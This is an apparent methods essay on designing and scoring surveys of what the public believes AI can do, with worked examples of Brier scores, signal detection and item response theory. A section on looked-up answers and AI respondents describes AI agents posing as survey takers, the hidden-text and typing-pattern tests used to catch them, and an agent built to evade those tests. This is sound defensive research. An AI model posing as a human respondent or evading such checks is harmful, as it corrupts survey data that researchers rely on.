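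The option to pass also affects opinion questions. In a US experiment reported in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, offering this option changed the estimates of what the public wants. Two polls about AI may therefore differ only because one of them offered it.

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Capability questions often take the form "AI can do X", so the bias inflates the share of people who appear to believe that AI can do it. One remedy is to give a random half of the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 60% of one half agree that AI can do X, and 55% of the other half agree that it can't. These shares add up to 115%, so some people would have agreed with either statement. If the bias is the same in both halves, the best estimate of the share who think AI can do X is 52.5%, the average of the 60% who agreed that it can and the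 45% who didn't agree that it can't.

Another remedy is to make people choose between two opposed statements, but these are hard to write well. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University survey in which 64% chose the statement that AI will undermine our sense of purpose "by replacing human beings in most tasks", and 36% chose the statement that it will bring greater purpose "by freeing human beings from most routine tasks". Both statements assume that AI will do most routine work. A respondent who doubts that has no way to say so, and the survey counts her as hopeful or fearful about something she doesn't expect.

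People's ratings of their own knowledge can't replace a test. When the polling company Public First surveyed Americans, 32% were confident that they could explain how modern AI models work. Yet people thought that the models were best at mathematics and worst at sounding sympathetic, at a time when only about 13% used a chatbot regularly. Early chatbots were nearly the opposite, since they wrote soothing messages easily but often got sums wrong. The belief about mathematics is much more accurate now because the models have improved. Self-ratings are still worth collecting, because comparing them with test scores can show whether people who feel well informed actually know more.

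### Answers that express an attitude

A person who dislikes AI may say that it can't write a decent letter to express that dislike. Similarly, research on political knowledge finds that when asked whether unemployment rose under a president from the other party, many Americans give the answer that favors their own party. Some know that answer is wrong but give it to support their party, while others don't know and guess the answer they prefer.

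Shen and colleagues tested how much survey design contributes to partisan gaps in factual answers. In 2017 they randomly assigned 1,253 MTurk workers to four versions of a nine-question quiz on topics including Barack Obama's birthplace and the causes of global warming. In the version most like a commercial poll, people were 35 percentage points more likely to choose the correct answer when it suited their party. Removing phrases such as "some people believe" did not change this gap. When the survey offered "don't know" and asked people not to guess or look things up, the gap fell to 21 points.

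The gap shrank because correct answers that suited the respondent's party became about 17 points less common, while correct answers that didn't suit it stayed about as common as before. We would expect this if many of the convenient correct answers had been lucky guesses. The experiment introduced the "don't know" option and the request not to guess together, so it can't separate their effects. When the team counted only confident correct answers as knowledge, the gap halved again.

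Money has a similar effect. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) paid respondents small sums for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. The experiments also showed that people are often aware that they don't know the answer. Political scientists still disagree about how much of the gap reflects real differences in belief, and Shen and colleagues cite several studies with contrary findings.

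Feelings about AI are probably weaker than party loyalty in the United States, so the distortion may be smaller, but the same precautions make sense. The survey should include hard tasks that AI can do and easy ones that it can't, so that neither enthusiasm nor hostility is enough for a good score. Questions about hopes and fears should come after the factual ones. The introduction should avoid phrases like "despite the hype", which reveal the pollster's opinion.

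If the budget allows, the researcher can pay a random half of the sample for accuracy and compare the two halves. With two options and 50 cents for a correct answer, a blind guess earns 25 cents on average, so a "don't know" answer has to pay more than that. If it pays 30 cents, anyone who is less than 60% sure earns more on average by saying they don't know.

Researchers should pay only half of the sample for correct answers, because payment rewards people for looking up the answer. It also rewards working out what the researcher considers correct, so a sceptic who thinks that companies rig the benchmarks may give the official figure without believing it.

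### Whom to ask

To estimate what a whole population believes, a researcher needs a sample that resembles it. For a probability panel, researchers invite people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as postal addresses. People sign up for opt-in panels themselves, usually to earn money. Pollsters then weight the answers so that the sample matches the population in age, education and similar traits. Weighting can't fully correct for traits that nobody measured, and people who sign up for paid online work may well know more about AI than others of the same age and education.

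Surveys differ even on how many people use AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) gives the exact figure as 49%, up from 33% in 2024. In the Searchlight survey a year earlier, 42% had never used one, which implies that 58% had. Rainie and Anderson report that 65% had used a large language model in the past week.

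These figures can't all describe the same population and the same behaviour, because anyone who used a chatbot in the past week has also used one at some point. Some of the difference may come from wording, since "chatbot" and "large language model" bring different products to mind, and the rest must come from differences in who answered. Anyone reporting a trend in AI use should therefore take all their data from one series of surveys.

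Having too many AI users in a sample distorts some results more than others. Regular users and everyone else gave almost the same answers about what AI does when it responds, so the 28% would barely change. But frequent users did better than non-users on how AI learns to write, so a sample with too many of them would make the public look better informed than it is.

A large sample doesn't solve this problem, and weighting makes it less precise than its size suggests. Searchlight's survey of 2,301 people had a margin of error of 3.2 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2 points, and one of about 940 people would match Searchlight's. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults from a probability panel and had a margin of 3.5 points. The two surveys are almost equally precise, and neither margin covers errors from asking the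 wrong people.

Opt-in samples are cheaper than probability samples and good enough for many experiments. In a test of whether a new wording changes the answers, random assignment makes the two groups comparable even when neither represents the country's population. Estimates of the percentage of Americans who hold a belief should come from a probability sample.

### Looked-up answers and AI respondents

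People taking an online survey about AI can search for the answers or ask a chatbot. YouGov's *The impact of question format on knowledge about politics and government* hypothesizes that letting people say how sure they are may reduce this temptation, because those who can admit doubt have less need to search. Researchers can also record when a respondent leaves the page, and include one question so obscure that a correct answer suggests the respondent looked it up.

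The harder problem is that software may answer the survey. In November 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood presented an AI agent that could complete surveys on its own. It passed nearly all of the commonly used checks, according to *Public opinion trends in American society*. In his abstract, which appears in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood calls the threat "potentially existential".

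Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (*Reply to Westwood*, 2026) object that this mixes up different problems. A person may use a chatbot to help with an answer or send an agent a link to a survey, or an agent may belong to a survey panel with its own account and history. Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey, which is much easier than keeping up a false identity for months. The distinction is sound, although one of the five authors works for Prolific, which sells access to survey respondents, and another used to advise it.

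It also helps to explain why the estimates vary so much:

- **People who use chatbots to write answers.** Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and looked for text that respondents had pasted in. They suspected AI help in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot on Prolific copied or pasted on a page with an open question. That is an upper limit, because people also copy and paste for innocent reasons.
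- **Agents that complete whole surveys.** Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that Prolific funded. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood declined to take part and pointed out that outsiders can't check Prolific's detection tool.

The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), because they first tried their tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. Only 2.4% of them failed any of the five best tests, while commercial agents with simple instructions failed every time. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, not clearly different from the human rate, to 41% on MTurk, though some of those who failed may have been people pasting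 text. The team also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of the tests. It passed them, but running it cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid $1.

Surveys about AI are especially vulnerable to distortion from responses that fail these tests. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to fill in surveys, and acceptability ratings were far higher among the responses that failed than among the rest. Removing the failed responses from the MTurk sample brought its average rating close to that of the people tested in person.

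The effect could be large on factual questions. Suppose that half of all people know an answer and that AI agents always get it right. If agents supply 41% of the responses, the survey's estimate of how many people know the answer will be about 70%. Agents can also make the public look less informed than it is. A model that doesn't search the web has no information about systems released after its training ended, so its answers about the best AI available may be out of date.

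Traditional attention checks, such as "select 'disagree' below", don't help much because chatbots pass them easily. The tests that worked best for Zhang and colleagues rely on differences between how people and software behave. Some detect typing that is unnaturally fast or regular. Others include an instruction in transparent text, which only software reads, or a question that a model can answer but almost no person can. Researchers should vary these tests, since someone who knows them can design an agent to get around them.

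Measures to stop survey respondents from using AI have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI use on Prolific after they asked people to avoid it, but there had been little before. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk made the data worse. The choice of platform mattered more than either measure. For a survey of the general public, a panel that invites its members is safer than one open to any person or program.

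### A short model questionnaire

This version is for adults in an online probability panel and takes about five minutes. The researcher randomizes the order of answer options when their order has no meaning, and gives half the sample the reversed wording of question 4.

*Introduction: "Many people have had no reason to follow this subject, so 'don't know' is a perfectly good answer. Please don't look anything up or ask an AI. 'The best AI model' means the best one that members of the public can use today, including paid versions."*

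1. How well could you explain to a friend what AI can and can't do today? (Very well / fairly well / not very well / not at all)
2. Imagine showing the best AI model 100 pictures of clocks with hands. How many would it read correctly? (0–100 / don't know)
3. Now think of the best AI model that people can use without paying. How many of the 100 clocks would it read correctly? (0–100 / don't know)
4. Some self-contained programming tasks take a skilled programmer about an hour. "The best AI model can finish most of these tasks without human help." (True / false / don't know) *Reversed wording: "can't finish most of these tasks".*
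5. How sure are you of your last answer? (0% = certain that it is wrong, 50% = a pure guess, 100% = certain that it is right; skip after "don't know")
6. *The screen shows a photograph of coffee mugs.* We asked the best AI model to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. Did it get the number right? (Yes / no / don't know)
7. Two years from today, how many of the 100 clocks will the best AI model read correctly? (0–100 / don't know)
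8. When a chatbot answers without searching the web, what is it mostly doing? (Composing a reply piece by piece from patterns it has learned / copying a reply from a store of answers / following a script / passing on a reply that a person wrote / don't know)
9. In your own words, what is one thing that you think AI still can't do? (Open answer; the survey software records typing and pasting, with the respondent's consent)
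10. In the past seven days, have you used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot? (Yes, a paid version / yes, only a free version / no / not sure)
11. Would you like AI to play a bigger part in your daily life than it does now, a smaller part, or about the same? (Bigger / smaller / about the same / no opinion)
12. Did you look up any answers or use AI during this survey? We will pay you the same either way. (Yes / no)

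## Scoring the accuracy of a whole population

Once the replies are in, the researcher has to sum up a mixture of ticks, counts and percentages. The obvious summary is the share correct:

share correct = correct answers / people asked

People who answered "don't know" stay in the denominator, because leaving them out would raise the score of a population in which very few people had an answer.

The share correct may be enough for a single true/false question, but it leaves out a lot on the clock question. Suppose the best model reads 50 of the 100 clocks. Respondents who say 0, 45 and 100 are all wrong, and the share correct doesn't show who was close or whether people rated AI too low or too high. It also counts a lucky guess as much as a firm belief.

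### The size and direction of errors

For numerical answers, the researcher can calculate two errors for each person:

signed error = belief − fact

absolute error = |belief − fact|

Suppose five people answer the clock question, where the correct answer is 50, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Their signed errors average zero, but their absolute errors average 24 clocks. Another five people all say 40, so their signed error averages −10 and their absolute error 10. The first group is right on average and includes someone with the exact answer, but its members are typically much further from the truth than those in the second group.

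A report on public beliefs needs both the absolute error and the signed error. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (Tabataba et al., 2017) lists mainly absolute measures and adds signed versions that keep the direction of the error. An absolute error of 24 clocks shows that people need better information, but not whether they overestimate or underestimate AI.

The choice of average also matters. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) pairs absolute error with the median and squared error with the mean. The median is safer for public surveys because a few people will misread the question or type 100 for everything, and their answers barely move it. If the answer key contains an accepted range, the error for an answer outside it is the distance to the nearest end. With a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, an answer of three hours is 2.3 hours too low, and an answer of 20 hours has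 no error.

### Confidence and the Brier score

Question 5 of the model questionnaire asks how sure people are of a true/false answer. To score it, the researcher turns each reply into a probability that the claim is true. Someone who ticks "false" and is 80% sure has given the claim a 20% probability of being true.

People are well calibrated if about 80% of their answers are right when they say they are 80% sure. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this for beliefs about AI. They asked 301 US residents how likely it was that a chatbot's answers were correct, sorted the replies into bands by confidence, and calculated:

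calibration error = sum over bands of (share of replies in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose people give 60% of their replies with 90% confidence, and 70% of those are right. They give the rest with 60% confidence, and 60% of those are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. As Steyvers and colleagues note, this number doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the researcher should add that the error here comes from overconfidence.

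Good calibration doesn't require any knowledge of AI. If half the claims in a quiz are true, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, takes account of both calibration and knowledge:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability a person assigns to a claim, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Some papers, such as *Calibration in Context* (2026), add up the squared gaps for every answer option, which doubles the score on a yes/no question. Comparing published scores therefore requires knowing which version each one uses.

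Squaring the gap gives respondents the best expected score when they report what they believe. Suppose a respondent thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true. If she says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100%, she can expect a worse score of 0.30. Without the squares, she would do better to exaggerate, because her expected gap would be 0.42 if she said 70% and 0.30 if she said 100%. Statisticians call a score "proper" if people can't improve their expected result by stating anything other than their best estimate, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains.

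The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, is also proper. But if even one person gives a true claim 0%, the average becomes infinitely bad. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) notes that capping the penalty makes the score improper. Members of the public often say 0% or 100%, so the Brier score is more practical.

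In 1973, Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate miscalibration and discrimination, the researcher groups replies by the probability stated. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that were true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the overall share of true claims, t. Uncertainty is t(1 − t), which is 0.25 when half the claims are true.

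For example, suppose people rate half of the claims 80% likely to be true and the other half 20%. Of the claims they rated at 80%, 60% are true, and of those at 20%, 40% are true. Miscalibration is 0.2² = 0.04 and discrimination is 0.1² = 0.01, so the score is 0.04 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.28. These people know something about AI, but they would have scored better, 0.25, by answering 50% every time. If they had been less confident and said 60% and 40%, they would have scored 0.24, a bigger improvement than they would get from learning a few more facts.

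A large number of replies can make a population's accuracy score look more certain than it is. If a thousand people each judge ten claims, the survey collects 10,000 replies but tests only ten claims, and another ten might have been easier. The margin of error should therefore allow for the choice of claims as well as the choice of people.

### Same average, different publics

Two populations can give the same average answer and still differ greatly in accuracy. Take the true claim that the best model can finish most one-hour programming tasks. In one country, half the people give it a 90% chance of being true and half give it 10%. In another, everyone gives it 50%, so the average is the same in both countries.

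In the divided country, half the people score 0.1² = 0.01 and the others 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.41. In the country where everyone says 50%, the average is 0.25. The difference comes from the spread of opinion:

average Brier score = (gap between the mean answer and the truth)² + variance of the answers

For the divided country, this is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and for the other it is 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes the general form of this split into bias and variance.

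The order of the calculation therefore matters. A researcher who averages the answers first and then scores the mean will get 0.25 for both countries. The choice of squared error also matters, because the average absolute error is 0.5 in both.

The country with the better score isn't necessarily better off. The divided country has many people who understand what AI can do, and if they include most of its programmers and managers, it may make better decisions about software. Its information campaign would also differ, because it would need to reach only half the population, most of whom are confidently wrong. The researcher should therefore publish the distribution of answers next to the score.

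### Better informed or more credulous

Suppose a television series about AI's achievements airs between two waves of a survey. Each wave contains equal numbers of true and false claims that AI can do something.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with true claims | 50% | 65% |
| Agree with false claims | 30% | 45% |
| Share correct | 60% | 60% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.26 | −0.13 |

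Viewers became more willing to believe any claim about AI, but no better at telling which were true. The series would have looked like a success if the survey had asked only about true claims, because the share correct would have risen by 15 points, whereas it would have fallen by 15 points if the survey had asked only about false ones.

The last two rows use signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception. The theory assumes that every claim strikes a person as more or less plausible, and that true claims seem somewhat more plausible on average. People say "true" when the plausibility passes a threshold. Discrimination, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average plausibility of true and false claims, and c measures where people set the threshold:

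d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of true claims that people accept, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of false claims they accept. The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(30%) is −0.52. Before the series, d′ is 0 − (−0.52) = 0.52. Afterwards it is 0.39 − (−0.13), which is 0.51 when calculated from unrounded values. The value of c is positive when people lean towards answering "false" and negative when they lean towards "true".

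Misinformation research shows why this distinction matters. The online games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* teach players to recognise fake news, and in early trials players trusted fake headlines less afterwards. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies and found that, where the true and fake headlines were comparable, players had become more suspicious of all news but no better at telling true from fake. By contrast, in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, time pressure lowered the share of correct judgments from 72.7% to 69.6% because people became worse at telling true from false, while their general readiness to say "true" stayed the same.

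Both waves also need claims of equal difficulty. A study of 1,002 adults at Indian universities found that *Bad News* improved discrimination, but all of them saw one set of headlines before the game and another after. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) gave 150 Indian participants the same headlines but randomly varied which set came first. They found no improvement, so the later headlines in the original study may have been easier. A survey about AI can take the same precaution by giving each half of the sample a different set of claims and swapping the sets in the next wave.

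If a survey includes reversed statements such as "AI can't do this", the researcher should code each answer by whether it implies that AI can do the task. Answering "true" to that statement would count as believing that AI can't. Then c measures the tendency to believe that AI can do things instead of the tendency to agree with statements.

Researchers disagree about how to measure discrimination when people rate claims on a scale instead of choosing true or false. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend subtracting the average rating of false claims from the average rating of true ones. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, object that the result depends on how people use the scale. When they modelled people who were equally good at telling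 true from false, the difference in average ratings on a seven-point scale was 0.997 for those who used every point about equally and 2.180 for those who mostly chose 1 or 7.

Higham and colleagues prefer the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings would give an AUC of about 0.5, and ratings that perfectly separate true claims from false ones would give 1. In their models, the AUC varied by only 0.019. Their objection is convincing for a survey about AI, since enthusiasts and critics may well use the ends of the scale more than other people do.

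Steyvers and colleagues used the same measure and found an AUC of only about 0.6 for participants judging whether a chatbot's answers were right. They tested older models such as GPT-3.5, so the result is weak evidence of how well people judge current AI. Longer explanations from the chatbot also produced a shift like the one after the invented television series, making people more confident in its answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones.

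### Doublings and log odds

An error of six hours means little until we know whether the right answer was seven hours or seven hundred. For a quantity that grows exponentially, such as the time horizons of AI models, it makes more sense to count errors in doublings:

error in doublings = log₂(belief / fact)

For the invented model with a 12-hour horizon, the two ways of counting look like this:

| Answer | Error in hours | Error in doublings |
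|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | −10.5 | −3 |
| 6 hours | −6 | −1 |
| 24 hours | +12 | +1 |
| 96 hours | +84 | +3 |

When errors are measured in hours, nobody can underestimate the model by more than 12, but overestimates have no limit. A population split evenly between guesses of 1.5 and 96 hours would seem to overrate AI by about 37 hours on average, even though half the guesses are eight times too low and half are eight times too high. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues describe the same problem with epidemic forecasts in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023). They show that an error on the logarithmic scale equals the error in the growth rate multiplied by the time that has passed. When they rescored real COVID-19 forecasts on this scale, the ranking of the forecasting models changed.

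Measuring errors in doublings also shows how out of date a belief is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that time horizons were doubling about every five months. At that pace, a person whose estimate is three doublings too low believes what was true about 15 months earlier.

The survey should still ask for hours. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) found that forecasts entered on a logarithmic scale were skewed towards high values, while those entered on an ordinary scale had little skew. Zero has no logarithm, so the researcher needs to set a minimum in advance, such as one minute.

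Percentage scores need a different scale because they can't go above 100. If a model succeeds 60% of the time and a respondent says 50%, he expects a quarter more failures than there are. If it succeeds 99% of the time and he says 89%, he is also ten points too low, but he expects eleven times as many failures. Log odds reflect this difference:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

error in log odds = log odds of the belief − log odds of the fact

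In log odds, the error is −0.41 for the respondent who says 50% instead of 60%, and −2.50 for the one who says 89% instead of 99%. Log odds suit decisions about whether to let AI work unsupervised, where rare failures matter most. Percentage points are a better guide for someone who checks every answer. Log odds also magnify small faults in the answer key, because a few wrongly marked tasks can turn a true 99.9% into a measured 99%. Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log odds, so the researcher has to replace them with values such as 0.5% and 99.5%.

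People also tend to overestimate the percentage of a population that belongs to a small group and underestimate the percentage that belongs to a large one, a bias unrelated to AI. The psychologist Landy cites a Gallup poll in which Americans put the LGBT share of the population at over 20%, when the true figure seemed closer to 3%. One explanation is that people who are unsure mix their estimate with a more general expectation. The Psychonomic Society's *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels* gives the example of someone who believes that basketball players are over seven feet tall but guesses about six foot ten because they remember the height of an average man.

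Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that this doesn't fully explain why people overestimate minorities, because their rarity also makes observers notice and remember them more. Either effect could appear in a survey about AI. Unsure respondents may give middling answers to everything, which would make them seem to overrate AI on tasks it usually fails and underrate it on tasks it nearly always passes. If a survey included only tasks that AI does well, the public would then seem to underestimate AI, whatever people thought of it. It helps to include tasks from the whole range of difficulty and to ask for a few percentages unrelated to AI for comparison.

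### Scoring a forecast with a range

Question 7 asks how many clocks the best model will read correctly in two years. A single number can be scored by its absolute error, but it doesn't show how unsure the person is. A longer survey could ask for a middle estimate and for a range that the person thinks has an 80% chance of containing the result. Bracher and colleagues explain how to score such answers:

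interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance between the outcome and the range

combined score = [½ × |y − m| + (α/2) × interval score] / 1.5

Here l and u are the ends of the range, m is the middle estimate, y is the outcome, and α is the chance that the outcome falls outside the range, which is 0.2 for an 80% range. The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. Otherwise, every clock outside adds ten points to the interval score. Suppose the model turns out to read 90 clocks:

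| Middle estimate | 80% range | Combined score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 to 95 | 5.7 |
| 80 | 0 to 100 | 10.0 |
| 70 | 65 to 75 | 17.3 |

A range of 0 to 100 is certain to contain the answer, but its width makes the score worse. The narrow range scores even worse because the outcome is 15 clocks above it. The researcher can separately report the width of the ranges, the penalties for forecasts that were too low and the penalties for forecasts that were too high. These show whether people were too vague, too pessimistic about AI or too optimistic.

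Forecasts of time horizons should be scored on a logarithmic scale, so that the score measures error in doublings. Averaging scores that are in different units would make no sense. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a study of AI forecasting systems, avoids this problem by comparing forecasters only within the same question.

### When old questions expire

A survey that runs every six months will have to replace some of its questions each time as AI improves. If the new questions are harder, the share of correct answers will fall even if people have learned something.

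Item response theory offers a way to link the waves. It places people and questions on one scale, so that the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's knowledge, θ, and the question's difficulty, b. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses its simplest form, the Rasch model:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Suppose a researcher replaces half of a survey's questions between spring and autumn because they expire. People get 50% of the kept questions right in spring and 60% in autumn. They get 60% of the expiring questions right in spring and 40% of the replacements right in autumn. The overall share correct falls from 55% to 50%.

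The kept questions show that knowledge rose. Their log odds went from 0 to 0.41, so if the spring public has θ = 0, the autumn public has θ = 0.41. The replacements must have a difficulty of 0.81 for that public to get 40% of them right. The formula then implies that the spring public would have got only 31% of them right. (This simplified version treats everyone in a wave as equally knowledgeable, whereas a full analysis would estimate the spread as well.)

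Ho and colleagues link AI benchmarks in a similar way, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They fix the scale by setting one benchmark's difficulty to zero. They leave out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because comparing models requires overlap in the benchmarks they took. A survey also needs several overlapping questions, since a single one might become easier just because it was in the news.

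A question whose correct answer has changed can't provide this overlap. When the best model goes from misreading most clocks to reading most of them correctly, everyone who always said that AI could read clocks becomes right without learning anything. Researchers should treat such a question as new, even if its wording is the same.

The method also assumes that answers are independent once we allow for a person's knowledge. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can fail for AI benchmarks, and it would fail for two questions about the same clocks. A single score also can't show that someone knows a lot about one use of AI and little about another. And if every claim in the survey is true, people who tend to say yes will get high scores even if they know little.

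The Rasch model can still help find bad questions. Under the model, people who do well on the rest of the survey should also do better on any given question. If they do worse, the answer key may be wrong, or the wording may lead the people who know most to reject the correct answer, as the word "guessing" might in the Searchlight survey.

### Building an index

To publish one number for each group, a researcher has to decide how much each claim counts. Counting every claim equally gives the most weight to the topic with the most questions, so it isn't a neutral choice. That topic would probably be software, because it has some of the best evidence for an answer key.

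The alternative is to give more weight to claims that affect decisions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the Brier score. People often act only when a probability passes some threshold, but the ordinary Brier score covers every threshold from 0% to 100%. The paper proposes a version limited to the thresholds that matter for the decision. For example, if a hospital will let AI write letters unsupervised only when its managers are at least 95% sure the letters will be safe, the decision is the same whether they are 20% or 40% sure.

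A small invented index shows how much the weights can matter. The survey contains six claims about software, four about pictures and two about advice on health, law and benefits. For each topic, the researcher turns a group's Brier score into points:

points = 100 × (1 − Brier score / 0.25)

Perfect answers score 100 points, and answering 50% every time scores 0. Confident mistakes can bring a group's score below 0, as they do here for the under-35s on advice.

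| Group | Software | Pictures | Advice | Index, every claim equal | Index, weighted by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 60 | 40 | −20 | 40 | 8 |
| 35 to 64 | 36 | 28 | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| 65 and over | 12 | 20 | 52 | 21 | 38 |

When every claim counts equally, the under-35s rank first and the over-65s last. For the final column, the researcher gave claims about advice 60% of the weight and the other topics 20% each, because far more people act on a chatbot's advice than use it to write software. With the same answers, this reverses the order. Both weightings are reasonable, and neither shows which group understands AI best in general.

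Guay and colleagues recommend that researchers state such value judgments openly and register their weights before collecting the data. It also helps to check how easily the ranking changes. If software and pictures split the remaining weight equally, the under-35s lead when advice gets less than 31% of the weight, and the over-65s lead when it gets more than a third. Between those two weights, the middle age group leads. Because the ranking changes so easily, the scores for each topic are more useful than the index.

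## What people believe about current AI, and why they err

The large American surveys of 2025 and 2026 contain very little that could go into an accuracy index. They measure how many people have heard of AI, use it, feel confident with it or expect it to do harm. One, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, includes a few statements about AI's mistakes that a researcher can mark right or wrong.

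### Awareness, attitude and a little accuracy

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of them had heard or read "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in 2022. When Pew asked what technology first comes to mind, about three in ten named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and 3% named search engines. Of all adults, 18% were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, 22% were somewhat confident, 8% had little or no confidence, and 51% didn't use chatbots. More than a third of chatbot users therefore rated their ability highly, but these answers don't show whether they were right.

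Pew researcher Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that Pew asks about awareness to track change over time, as it did when the internet was new. That is a good reason to ask, but what people say they have heard is a rough measure even of awareness. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of one survey, with 1,330 US adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. The 1,241 people who took part in both waves rated how much they had heard, read or seen about AI, from "nothing at all" to "a great deal", and the correlation between their two answers was only 0.56. Few people can have gone from hearing a great deal to hearing little in four months, so much of the difference is probably noise.

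Most of Annenberg's other questions are about how AI will affect the country over the next ten years, so they don't measure what people believe AI can do today. In the summer, 18% expected AI's overall impact to be positive and 39% expected it to be negative. Expectations depended heavily on the subject, with 57% expecting a positive effect on medical research (asked in the spring) but only 12% expecting one on jobs (asked in the summer).

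The Wisconsin survey comes closer to measuring accuracy. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 2,519 US adults online in October 2025. Five of their statements have a correct answer:

| Statement | Correct answer | Right | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Even when an AI gives a definitive answer, it might still be wrong" | Agree | 74% | 20% | 5% |
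| "If AI is connected to the internet, it will never make things up" | Disagree | 68% | 24% | 9% |
| "AI may give you a wrong answer when you ask it a fact" | Agree | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| "With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell you the truth" | Disagree | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| "AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way" | Disagree | 49% | 36% | 15% |

Most people know that AI makes mistakes, but fewer know that a careful user can't prevent them all. Large majorities accepted the true statements and few accepted the false ones, so the good scores don't come from people agreeing with everything. The results also support the suspicion that the Searchlight question about "hallucinations" tested vocabulary, since only 40% of the Wisconsin sample said they knew what people mean by the word, far fewer than knew about the behaviour itself.

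These five statements can reveal overestimation of AI but not underestimation. Every correct answer implies that AI is fallible, so a person who considers AI useless for everything would get full marks. Eom and colleagues also asked about abilities, and found that 49% agreed that generative AI can produce reliable content and 26% agreed that it can tell true from false. Those answers can't be scored, because the statements about abilities don't specify a task or a success rate.

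International polls have the same limits. Slashdot's *Stanford Report Highlights Growing Disconnect Between AI Insiders and Everyone Else* (2026) repeats global figures from Stanford's yearly report, but these measure attitudes rather than beliefs about what AI can do. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59%, and the share who said such products make them nervous rose from 50% to 52%.

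Surveys about specific tasks would be more useful, but they don't always ask what AI can do now. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asks each respondent how much they would trust an AI agent to complete nine randomly chosen tasks, which measures trust rather than beliefs about ability. YouGov asked Americans to compare AI with human professionals on 30 tasks, but it asked about AI ten years from now.

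### Generalising from one answer to another

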